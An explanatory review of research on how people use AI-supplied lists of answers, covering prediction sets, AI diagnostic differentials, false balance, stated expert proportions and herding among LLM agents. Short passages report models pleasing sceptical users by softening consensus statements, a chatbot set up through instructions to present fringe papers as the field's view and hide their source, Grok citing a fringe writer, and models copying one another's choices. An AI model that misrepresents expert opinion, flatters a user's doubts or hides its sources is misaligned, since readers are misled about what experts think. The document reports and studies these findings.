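*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested unranked prediction sets, with both the model's order and its confidences hidden. The researchers compared these sets with lists that always had three entries. They matched how often the two kinds of list contained the right answer, and participants knew these rates.

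The experiment had 450 participants and three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw three-entry lists and 50 saw sets, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 entries.

People with sets were more accurate than people with three-entry lists on all three tasks. The advantage was moderate, about half a standard deviation. On the emotion task, for example, people with sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists.

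The sets helped most when they had only one entry. A reader can infer from a single entry that the model is fairly sure, and from five that it isn't, so the length of a set worked as a weight on the whole answer even though no entry had its own weight. Making the emotion sets slightly longer, with an average of 2.8 entries instead of 2.5, left fewer sets with a single entry, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

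The sets' varying length may also have helped people decide when to look beyond the list. The sets contained the right answer in 94%, 92% and 98% of cases on the three tasks, and people chose an answer from them 95%, 92% and 99% of the time. People chose from the three-entry lists 97%, 94% and 99% of the time, so on two of the tasks they relied on the fixed lists slightly more than they should have. The differences are small, and the researchers did not plan a statistical test of them.

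Hiding the order kept people from always following the model's first choice, which would have made them more accurate on average on two tasks. On the emotion task, that choice was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than the average person with a set. It also beat people with sets on the naming task, but not on the photographs. Whether readers gain from seeing the model's order therefore depends on how its first choice compares with their own judgement, and on whether they can tell when to overrule it.

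Some systems require people to choose an answer from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez with 16 possible labels, in which people tended to be more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could pick any label. A similar restriction on an unranked list of expert positions could exclude the best answer, and no one would know how often that happened.

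### Doctors who receive an AI differential

Doctors can usually think of diagnoses that an AI system has not suggested. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 Japanese doctors read 16 medical histories that software had compiled from patients' answers to questions. Half the doctors also saw the software's ten most likely diagnoses. Each doctor had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and the answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

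The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI lists included the right diagnosis. When the list included it, 84.1% of answers from doctors with the list were correct, compared with 72.7% from doctors without it. When the list omitted it, the figures were 30.7% and 38.6%. With only 22 doctors, either difference could be due to chance, but both are in the expected direction. Across all cases, the two groups were almost equal, at 57.4% and 56.3%.

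If those differences are real, the net effect on accuracy depends mainly on how often the list contains the answer. If a list contained it 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by 11.4 points in those cases and fall by 7.9 points in the rest, for an average gain of about 9 points.

Harada and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake among doctors who had the list. When the right diagnosis was on the list, doctors failed to write it down 15.9% of the time. Across all cases, 14.8% of answers consisted entirely of wrong diagnoses from the list. The second mistake occurred in 25.0% of answers from doctors in their first two years of practice and 9.4% of answers from fully trained doctors.

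*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), a further analysis of the same trial, compares doctors who saw the AI list with doctors who didn't, which the radiology study did not do. When the list was wrong, 56.1% of the diagnoses written by doctors who saw it were also on the list, as were 39.9% of those written by doctors who didn't. The list therefore accounts for about 16 percentage points of the overlap, and many mistakes that seem to come from following the AI are ones doctors would have made anyway.

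The AI list changed doctors' second and third diagnoses more than their first. The share of diagnoses that matched an AI entry was higher with the list than without it, by 10 points for first diagnoses, 18 for second and 19 for third. Most of the more experienced doctors said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most of the newest had looked at it soon after reading the case. This may be one reason the newest doctors copied more of its mistakes.

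A larger study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), gave 302 difficult published cases to 20 American doctors. Two doctors per case each wrote a differential of up to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised theirs using search engines and medical references. The other could also question AMIE, a medical language model based on Google's PaLM 2, and began with a suggested request for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

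| Differential | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped doctors more with choosing which diagnoses to list than with ranking them. Compared with search, it raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by 7 percentage points, but the share that ranked it first by only 1 point. Lists also got longer, from 6.4 entries without help to 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but one extra entry is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

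Doctors using AMIE added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, while doctors using search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. Doctors therefore didn't seem to drop right diagnoses more often with AMIE than with search. But doctors using AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, and McDuff and colleagues report that the doctors tended to stick to their first lists.

Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see an AI's list may protect them from a wrong list, but may also make them slow to accept a correct one. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that found diagnostic software's suggestions more useful before doctors had formed their own hypotheses than afterwards. Neither trial of AI differentials varied the timing or compared list formats.

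### Answers that the list leaves out

Spitzer and colleagues suspect that naming five diagnoses discouraged the radiologists from thinking of a sixth. They draw on research into fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong, such as why a car won't start. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how well people notice that branches are missing from such a diagram. According to Spitzer and colleagues, this line of research suggests that naming more options strengthens the illusion that the list is complete.

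Their own experiment couldn't test that idea because every differential had five entries. The image experiment offers some indirect support. On familiar images, 39% of people who saw one label took all their answers from the display, compared with 95% of those who saw ten labels and 90% of those who saw sets. People who saw one label searched for alternatives more often. But a longer list is also more likely to contain the answer a person would have given without it, so these figures don't prove that the list narrowed anyone's thinking.

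A more recent study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), shows both outcomes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave members of the public questions on science, reading comprehension, factual research and deception by AI systems. They chose 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation for each.

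On 18 of these questions, most people answered correctly even though both suggestions were wrong. On another 15, both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them answered incorrectly, although most people without suggestions answered correctly. Some of the 15 were tedious logic puzzles that a careful person could solve, but accepting a suggestion was easier. Others called for judgements about humour or taste, where people might have done better to trust themselves.

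The suggestions still raised people's accuracy overall, from 28.4% to 38.3% on the 122 questions that Xu and colleagues kept for their main test. About two-thirds of the extra correct answers were on the 46 questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly when asked directly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but not well.

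### Separating order from numbers

In all the ranked lists above, the first entry was also the one the model rated most likely. A reader who chose it might have been swayed by its position or might have sensibly relied on the model's estimate. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by varying the entry's position in the list.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 30% of readers choose lobectomy when it is in the middle of an alphabetical list, and 40% choose it when a different alphabetical arrangement puts it first. Position alone would account for the extra 10 points. If 65% chose it at the top of a list they knew was ranked, the further 25 points would come from knowing that it was ranked. Showing a credence of 0.95 beside lobectomy could then raise the share to 80%, while showing 0.36, just ahead of surveillance at 0.34, could lower it to 50%, because readers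 would see that the lead was tiny.

There is little evidence on how position alone affects people's choices. The Latin American recommendations on thyroid surveillance warn that patients favour the first option they hear, but this warning is based on experience rather than an experiment. Xu and colleagues noticed that people sometimes settled on the model's first suggestion and dismissed the second when the second was right. However, they saw this in two groups of difficult questions that together supplied only seven examples, and they didn't test whether swapping the order of the suggestions changed people's choices.

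There is better evidence that people look for a ranking even when a list has no numbers. Half of the participants in the image experiment who said they trusted the sets reported concentrating on the top suggestions. About half of those who said they trusted the ten-label lists reported relying on labels with high confidence, such as 50% or more. Numbers may therefore give readers a way to judge an entry other than by its position. These findings come from only 26 people with sets and 35 with ten-label lists, who were describing their own strategies.

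The wording of a list can also give its entries different weights. GPT-4's differential for the woman with the eye tumour labelled its first entry the "best fit" and its last the "least likely". Such phrases may have contributed as much as the order to the radiologists' readiness to follow the first entry.

Current design advice favours ranking. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of guidelines, advises designers to list the most likely option first and to consider selecting it by default, provided they know how the system's confidence relates to the quality of its results. That condition deserves more emphasis than the rule, because people in these experiments already accepted too many wrong answers, and a default is even easier to accept than the first entry in a list.

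### Comparisons still to make

Three of the experiments varied what a list showed, but none changed only the order or only the numbers.

| Study | Lists shown | In the model's order? | Numbers beside entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Five diagnoses | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten labels | Yes | Yes |
| | Sets of varying length | Yes | No |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Three labels | No | No |
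| | Sets of varying length | No | No |

A direct test would give everyone the same entries and explanations, but each person would see either an alphabetical or a ranked list, with or without probabilities. Comparing the two lists without probabilities would show the effect of ranking. Adding probabilities to each would show the effect of numbers, including whether they make people more willing to pass over a first entry that is only slightly ahead. Rotating the alphabetical order would measure the effect of position. None of these studies ran such a test, and none added a line for "something not listed" to see whether it prompts people to look further.

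The entries would also need to include expert positions, not only diagnoses. Researchers can't score a patient's choice between surveillance and surgery as right or wrong, so they would have to measure something else, such as whether she can accurately describe the experts' disagreement or whether her choice fits the priorities she stated beforehand. They could also give some patients credences, others evidence grades and others practitioner shares for the same three treatments. The existing experiments didn't compare these weights, so they can't show whether people take a treatment's popularity as a sign that it will probably work.

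As models improve, the harm from wrong first entries will become harder to measure. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in 7 of the 20 radiology cases. A model that was right 95% of the time would do so in about one. To learn how often doctors catch these mistakes, researchers would need far more cases or would have to insert mistakes deliberately.

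## Do stated proportions correct the impression left by opposing views?

The experiments on ranked lists tested whether people reached the right answer. Someone who reads several expert positions also forms an impression of how far the experts agree, and that impression can be wrong even if every sentence is true. For example, a news report that quotes one scientist who says humans are warming the planet and one who denies it creates false balance, because it makes the two sides look evenly matched. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) puts the share of climate experts who accept that humans are warming the planet at about 97%.

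False balance usually comes from an attempt to be fair. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger, who argued that balanced coverage weights each side by the evidence, not equally. A recent example of false balance is the September 2025 coverage of the US president's warning about paracetamol in pregnancy. According to the medical review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, the coverage misled the public by treating the president's claims and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

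Journalism researchers propose weight-of-evidence reporting as a remedy. As Sharon Dunwoody described it in 2005, reporters still present the opposing views, but they also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience. The BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR later issued similar advice. An AI answer does the same when it sets out several positions and gives the share of practitioners who hold each one. This works only if readers let the stated shares override the impression that the opposing views create.

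### An exact count beside two comments

Koehler tested stated proportions under conditions that favoured them, because everyone in his experiments saw exactly how expert opinion was divided. Some people also read one comment from each side.

The experts in the first three studies were film critics. American participants saw tables showing how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received. They then estimated each film's score on Metacritic, a website that combines critics' reviews into a score out of 100. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and were divided on the other five. One group saw only the tables, while another also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such.

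People who read the opposing excerpts distinguished less between the good and the mediocre films. The table shows the gap between their average estimates for the two kinds of film. The last column gives the effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Study | People analysed | Gap with counts only | Gap with counts and opposing reviews | Effect size (d) |
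|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 184 | 35.4 points | 34.3 points | 0.29 |
| 1b | 275 | 33.2 points | 32.8 points | 0.35 |
| 1c | 281 | 35.1 points | 30.5 points | 0.59 |

Koehler calculated the effect sizes after adjusting for how each person used the scale, so they don't exactly follow the raw gaps. The effect was largest in the third study, where people had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. Koehler suggests that the effect could also be stronger for ordinary readers, who may pay more attention to quotations than to background figures.

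The counts still had more influence than the opposing reviews. Even in the third study, the reviews removed less than 5 points from a gap of about 35. The reviews also gave people some information that the table didn't, because they showed how harsh the negative opinions were. But in the first study, people who read the excerpts were less accurate about the films' true scores, so the excerpts misled them. In the other two studies, accuracy did not differ significantly.

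The effect on perceived agreement was much larger. At the end of the third study, people rated how much the critics had agreed. The average was 3.63 for those who saw only counts and 2.53 for those who read opposing reviews, a difference of about one standard deviation. A third group, who read two typical reviews of each film, gave an average of 4.48. Part of this difference may come from the wording of the question, which asked whether "the reviews of a movie" often disagreed. People who had just read two opposing reviews could reasonably have answered about those two.

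The fourth study avoided that ambiguity. Koehler took real results from the panel of economists that the Clark Center now runs and left out members who gave no opinion. Each participant saw the percentages for one of four statements, summarised here:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
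| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some of the 393 people in the analysis also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed. Everyone then rated the panel's agreement from 1 to 7, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 other economists would agree with the statement.

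The second question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the comments. For the carbon tax, the chance is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. For the minimum wage, it is about 35%.

When Koehler combined the three measures, the comments clearly lowered perceived agreement on the first two statements, where the economists nearly all agreed, but hardly changed it on the others. This difference was small, explaining about 3% of the variation in people's ratings that other factors left over. It was statistically significant for the general rating and for the pair of economists, but not for the prediction about 20 more. People may therefore have remembered the percentages fairly well but still felt that the experts were divided.

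Because of that feeling, people who read both comments distinguished less between the statements when judging whether economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The order of the comments again mattered. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.25 when the supportive comment came first and 2.87 when the critical one did. Whether the table came before or after the comments made no significant difference.

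### Why the comments might keep their influence

Koehler proposes four explanations, which his studies were not designed to separate. First, people may forget to allow for how the evidence was chosen. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even though they knew the researchers had picked him because he was unusual. Readers may likewise know that a dissenting economist belongs to the 2% and still give that economist's comment too much weight.

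Another possibility is that two opposing comments lead readers to think in terms of two camps. When people divide possibilities into two categories, their estimates tend to drift towards an even split. Or the conflict may make readers generally uncertain, and so less willing to say that the experts agree strongly.

The last explanation is dilution, in which useless information can weaken the influence of useful information. Comments that seem to cancel out are useless here because they give the reader no information about the overall division of opinion. Koehler thinks this explanation less likely because two typical film reviews didn't blur people's judgements the way opposing ones did. However, in both studies the group with typical reviews scored between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the result is weak evidence against dilution.

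Each explanation suggests a different fix. If readers neglect how the comments were chosen, an answer could include a reminder that a view was chosen because it was unusual. If they think in terms of two camps, Koehler suggests showing comments in proportion to how common each view is. That would be awkward for the carbon tax, where 93% support and 2% opposition would require about 46 supportive comments for each critical one. Dividing the text proportionally has the same problem, since a view held by 2% would get ten words of a 500-word answer.

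The results for the divided panels suggest that equal space does little harm when opinion is split. In the Greek thyroid survey, endocrinologists split 47%, 31% and 21% across three treatments, so giving each a paragraph would probably not mislead readers much. Adding a paragraph of the same length on thermal ablation, which 1% chose, would be more likely to mislead them, even with the percentage beside it.

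### Studies in which a statement helped

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports more encouraging results from three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about where most experts stood showed no such drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. The psychologist David Rapp says in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* that people use a reminder of the consensus when they are given one.

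Kohl, Kim and colleagues also found that telling readers how experts were divided could reduce some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims created (*The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, 2016).

The statement can also come first. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, divided 714 Americans into five groups. Four of them read a mock news article in which contrarian scientists rejected the mainstream view of climate change. Before the article, some of these people read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming, some read an explanation of false balance, and some read both. Everyone later estimated the level of agreement:

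| What people read | Average estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| No article or message | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| Explanation of false balance, then article | 70.0% |
| 97% statement, then article | 86.1% |
| Both messages, then article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points. Reading the 97% statement first left the estimate about 23 points higher than reading the article alone. The explanation of false balance returned the estimate to roughly its starting level, but people could not learn the true figure from it.

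*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested proportions shown through the makeup of a panel. Across three experiments, 887 people, mostly German students, watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. The panel had either three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, or five supporters and one opponent. In the first two experiments only one person from each side spoke, and in the third everyone did.

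Watching the discussion lowered people's intention to get the vaccine, and a larger majority of supporters on the panel did not reliably reduce this effect. In the second experiment, 80% of participants correctly recalled how many supporters were on the panel, and the results were the same among people who passed every attention check.

A short warning before the discussion did help. It explained false balance without saying whether the coming programme had that fault. In both experiments that used it, the warning slightly reduced the damage to people's intentions and to their confidence in the vaccine. It also protected their general attitudes in one experiment, but not clearly in the other. Some participants may have taken the warning as a hint about how the researchers wanted them to answer. The opponent was also wrong by design, so the experiments can't show whether such a warning would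 make people dismiss a minority view that deserved a hearing.

### Why the results differ

The studies made different comparisons, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koehler | Exact count, with or without opposing comments | Comments reduced perceived agreement where it was high |
| Imundo | Contrarian views, with or without a later statement of the consensus | Statement prevented the drop in perceived consensus |
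| Cook and colleagues | One-to-one article, with or without an earlier 97% statement | Statement raised perceived consensus |
| Schmid and colleagues | Panel of three against three, or five against one | No reliable difference in attitudes or intentions |

Koehler asked how much opposing comments reduce the effect of a number, while Imundo and Rapp asked how much a statement adds when readers see opposing views. A statement can help considerably and still have less influence when opposing comments appear beside it. To measure both effects, a single study would need four groups: no information, the comments alone, the number alone, and both together. Cook and colleagues had every group except one that read only the 97% statement, so their average of 86.1% can't show whether the article lowered people's estimates.

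The tasks also differed. Koehler's participants were shown the number and only had to interpret it, so there was little room for improvement. Most people in the climate studies began with estimates well below 97%, so the statement corrected their underestimate.

Timing seems less important. Statements helped when they came before the opposing view in one study and after it in another, and the position of Koehler's table didn't significantly change perceived agreement. But no experiment here tested the same climate statement both before and after the opposing view.

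The five-to-one panel may have failed because viewers had to infer the balance of expert opinion from the guest list. They may have thought that the producers had invited more people from one side. Even if they took the ratio literally, five out of six is 83%, well below the near-unanimity on many vaccines. Schmid and colleagues raise the possibility that only an overwhelming majority persuades people, but note that another study found an effect with a ratio of four to one. Another possible reason is that Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions, which are harder to change than an estimate of what experts think.

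### From perceived agreement to belief and action

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) shows that last difference clearly. The researchers recruited 10,527 people, mainly through social media and mailing lists. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day, so that merely seeing the number 97 could not explain a higher estimate in the first group.

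The table's last column expresses each effect size as the share of the control group that the average reader of the climate statement would outscore. If the statement had no effect, that share would be 50%. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Share of control group outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
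| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The statement therefore changed people's views of what scientists believed much more than it changed people's own beliefs. There was weak evidence that it had no direct effect on support for action. Earlier studies, mostly American, had similar results. Pooled analyses put the effect on perceived consensus at 0.56 and the effects on personal beliefs and worry at about 0.1.

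Before reading anything, participants put the consensus at 85% on average, and two thirds had a university degree, so some had little room to raise their estimates. The statement corrected estimates most among those who started with the lowest ones, including people on the political right and those who trusted climate scientists less. A second version added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, but it had no greater effect on belief, worry or support than the first.

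The effect declined similarly in the experiment by Cook and colleagues, which did include an opposing view. Compared with people who read only the article, those who first read the 97% statement scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on perceived consensus, 0.3 higher on acceptance of human-caused warming and 0.2 higher on support for climate policies. The article itself significantly affected only perceived consensus.

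Later misinformation can also undo some of a statement's effect. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a reanalysis of two American experiments. In the first, 207 people read a consensus message, and some then saw a fabricated petition suggesting that thousands of scientists rejected human-caused climate change. The petition made them perceive less scientific agreement.

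A pluralistic answer hasn't necessarily failed if it has only a small effect on what readers believe. A view can be wrong even if most practitioners hold it, so readers may have good reasons to keep their own opinion. If the answer is meant to describe a dispute accurately, it should be judged by whether readers can say afterwards how the experts are divided. Designers should expect stated shares to have much less effect on what people do.

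### Fringe sources and sceptical users

A stated proportion can correct false balance only if the AI system gets the proportion right. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested how easily fringe physics could dominate an answer. They asked ChatGPT 5.1 questions about gravitational waves and about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and which physicists can measure but not yet explain. Two physicists marked each answer out of ten.

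The standard version kept to mainstream physics. Its answers about gravitational waves averaged 7.9. The physicists gave scores of 6 and 10 to its statement that a deeper theory could probably explain the fine-structure constant. The expert answer was that nobody knows yet.

The researchers then built two special versions by uploading ten papers on each subject from viXra, an online archive for alternative views. They told these versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references traceable to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the model needed no retraining. On the same questions about gravitational waves, the average mark fell to 1.4.

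The fringe versions presented only one side. One stated that "across the literature" physicists consistently derive the fine-structure constant from a deeper law. That literature consisted of the ten uploaded papers, which disagreed about what the law was. The wording misrepresents the share of practitioners who hold this view, even without giving a number. An honest system could make the same mistake if it searched a small or slanted collection and described the results as the field's view. An answer that gives a share should therefore identify the experts or papers counted.

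Chatbots can also cite fringe sources in ordinary use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) began with a conversation in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, cited an ethnonationalist writer as a valid reference, although mainstream evolutionary biologists reject his views. A single conversation can't show how often this happens.

Another worry is that a model will give a falsely balanced answer to please a doubtful user. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept the questions the same but varied whether the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 responses.

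None of the models switched to false balance on climate change. When users expressed strong scepticism, Llama used phrases asserting the consensus nearly three times as often. Qwen used them somewhat more often and in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but a separate judge model also rated Llama's answer to the sceptic as more assertive than its answer to the neutral user in 63.6% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance.

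The results were less reassuring on vaccines, where Llama used fewer such phrases when correcting myths for a strongly sceptical user. In five-turn conversations about climate change, it became firmer when correcting myths but less firm when stating facts. These conversations covered only a few questions, and larger models may behave differently.

Even a model that becomes firmer has a problem if its answer includes weights, because the stated share should be the same for a sceptic and a believer. A user's doubt is not evidence about the climate or about what scientists think. A developer could test this by asking for the percentage in each tone. Cheon measured how strongly the models asserted the consensus, not whether they reported its size consistently.

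### Tests inside chatbot answers

Few experiments have studied people reading weighted AI answers. The closest is *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which showed participants a screenshot of a correct or incorrect chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions included a note suggesting high confidence, such as a claim that plant experts agreed with the approach, or low confidence, such as a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. Participants rated the answer's accuracy before learning whether it was correct.

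Each participant saw only one position, so this design can show whether a claim of expert agreement makes a single answer more believable, but not whether a percentage corrects the impression left by two opposing positions. A note that experts agree also leaves out the percentage, so a reader can't tell whether 60% or 97% of them agree.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. On fact-checking questions, where the AI was always right, people's agreement with it rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its response. The position people thought the AI had taken also differed noticeably from the one it had taken. A test of weighted answers should therefore ask readers both what they believe and what share of experts they think holds each view. Otherwise, researchers couldn't distinguish readers who rejected the majority view from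 those who never realised it was the majority view.

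## When is it better to leave positions unranked?

An accurate weight can help readers who notice and use it, but in some disputes a designer may have good reason not to offer one. There may be nothing for the weight to measure, or it may depend on whom the designer decides to count, and publishing it may change the practice it describes.

### Disputes about values

As the thyroid case showed, doctors can disagree purely because they value different outcomes. A credence of 0.6 in one doctor's advice would then not measure anything. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's rules for its models, similarly says that models often work in areas without "one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". It adds that greater intelligence doesn't determine which values a model should put first.

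Some philosophers would reply that people can assign probabilities to moral views. Someone might give a credence of 0.3 to the view that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and eat less meat as a result. But nobody can test that credence against outcomes, so the maker of an AI system couldn't show users that the system's 0.3 was better than their own 0.1 or 0.9.

The share of practitioners who hold each position can still be useful here. If 70% of doctors would rather remove a small cancer than watch it, that figure can help a patient predict the advice she'll get at the next clinic, but it gives her little reason to adopt the doctors' priorities. An unranked list is usually more honest for the choice between values. But most disputes also involve questions of fact, and the case against credences doesn't apply to those.

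### Who counts as an expert

Suppose a survey finds that 30% of 200 endocrinologists and 75% of 100 surgeons favour an early operation. Together, 135 of the 300 favour it, or 45%. If the survey had reached 200 surgeons, with opinion in each specialty split the same way, the combined share would have been 52.5%, a majority.

Real surveys can diverge even more. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 15% of respondents accepted or leaned towards belief in God, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion the figure was about 70%. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers may be more likely to choose that specialism, so there is no neutral way to decide which figure better represents expert opinion.

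A flat list doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody still has to decide whose positions qualify. That decision can even matter more in a flat list than in a weighted answer. Suppose 980 experts divide among three positions, and 20 people of doubtful standing all hold a fourth. If a designer counts the 20 as experts, the fourth position gets a 2% share in a weighted answer but is one of four entries in a flat list.

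When people disagree about who counts as an expert, it is better to name the group used and, where possible, also give the shares for a second group. If two reasonable definitions of "expert" put the positions in opposite orders, the designer has no good basis for a single ranking by share.

### Rough estimates and near ties

Readers can mistake a guessed credence for a measurement, and leaving out the number avoids this false precision. But readers who have to act will form some impression of how likely each position is, and some will treat positions on an unranked list as equally likely. Rough weights are worth giving to those readers if the weights are closer to the truth than equal ones.

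The Brier score makes this comparison exact. Stated weights do better than equal ones if

sum of (w − p)² < sum of (1/k − p)²

Here w is the weight stated for each position, p is the true chance that the position is correct, and k is the number of positions. If the true chances are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the right side is about 0.127, and equal weights do better only if the typical error in the stated weights exceeds about 20 percentage points. If the true chances are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, the right side is about 0.008, and equal weights do better once the typical error exceeds about 5 points.

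Rough weights are most useful when one position is far ahead, which is also when a flat list misleads readers most. In a near tie, a flat list leaves out very little, and the designer can add a sentence explaining that no position has a clear lead. Nobody knows in advance the true chance that each position is right, but a designer can estimate a system's typical error from similar questions with known answers.

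A reader who mainly wants to avoid a disaster can do without weights if she has a well-chosen prediction set, but a list of expert positions is rarely a good substitute. A prediction set needs a known rate of including the right answer, and such lists rarely have one.

### Published shares that change practice

If an AI answer tells specialists that most of their colleagues choose lobectomy, some of them may switch to lobectomy, and the next survey will find a larger majority. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied this kind of feedback in a 2006 experiment called Music Lab. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats its design with language models.

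Music Lab's participants visited online markets that all offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In each of two experiments, eight markets showed how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song, and a ninth hid the counts. Each count included only downloads from its own market, so the researchers could compare how the same songs fared in eight separate runs.

Visible counts made success more unequal, with popular songs taking a larger share of downloads. They also made it less predictable, because the same song could do well in one market and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity, than in the first, which arranged them at random. The songs' appeal still mattered. Later work by Salganik and Watts found that songs with strong appeal could eventually recover from a bad start, and a reanalysis by Van de Rijt found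 that popularity moved closer to appeal as downloads accumulated.

These results may not carry over to professionals. Music Lab recruited most of its participants through a website for teenagers, and choosing a bad free song did them no harm. A surgeon can rely on training, published trials and her own patients, so she has less need to copy strangers. But a doctor who departs from common practice may have to defend the decision to colleagues or in court. One patient's recovery also rarely shows whether another treatment would have worked better, so a worse treatment could stay popular for years. Music Lab makes feedback among doctors plausible, but it can't show how large the effect would be.

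Ranking two positions could be riskier than stating the share of experts who hold each, because a ranking can turn a near tie into a clear majority for whichever position happened to lead a survey. Suppose that 52% of specialists, left to themselves, would choose treatment A and 48% would choose treatment B. A random survey of 100 specialists has about a 30% chance of putting B ahead. Now suppose that an AI answer ranks the survey's leader first, 30% of specialists adopt that treatment, and the rest decide for themselves. If A is ranked first, its share rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.52, or 66%. If B is ranked first, A's share falls to 0.70 × 0.52, or 36%.

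If the answer instead accurately gave A's share as 52%, and the same 30% of specialists copied that split, A's overall share would stay at 52%. The next survey would still be weaker evidence than the first, because fewer of its respondents would have made up their own minds.

Language models may copy one another even more readily than people do. Hashemi and colleagues had 13 models play thousands of listeners, who one after another read song titles and lyrics and recommended the songs they liked. When the listeners could see earlier recommendations, their choices drifted from those the same model made without seeing any. On average, the drift was about nine times as large as in the human data when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were sorted by popularity. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison with people. More capable models tended to drift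 less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when the songs were sorted.

Even when songs appeared in random order, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal did in 12 of the 13 models. Sorting the songs increased the drift in 12 models. If AI systems begin to consult one another's published weights, an accidental early lead could therefore grow without any new evidence.

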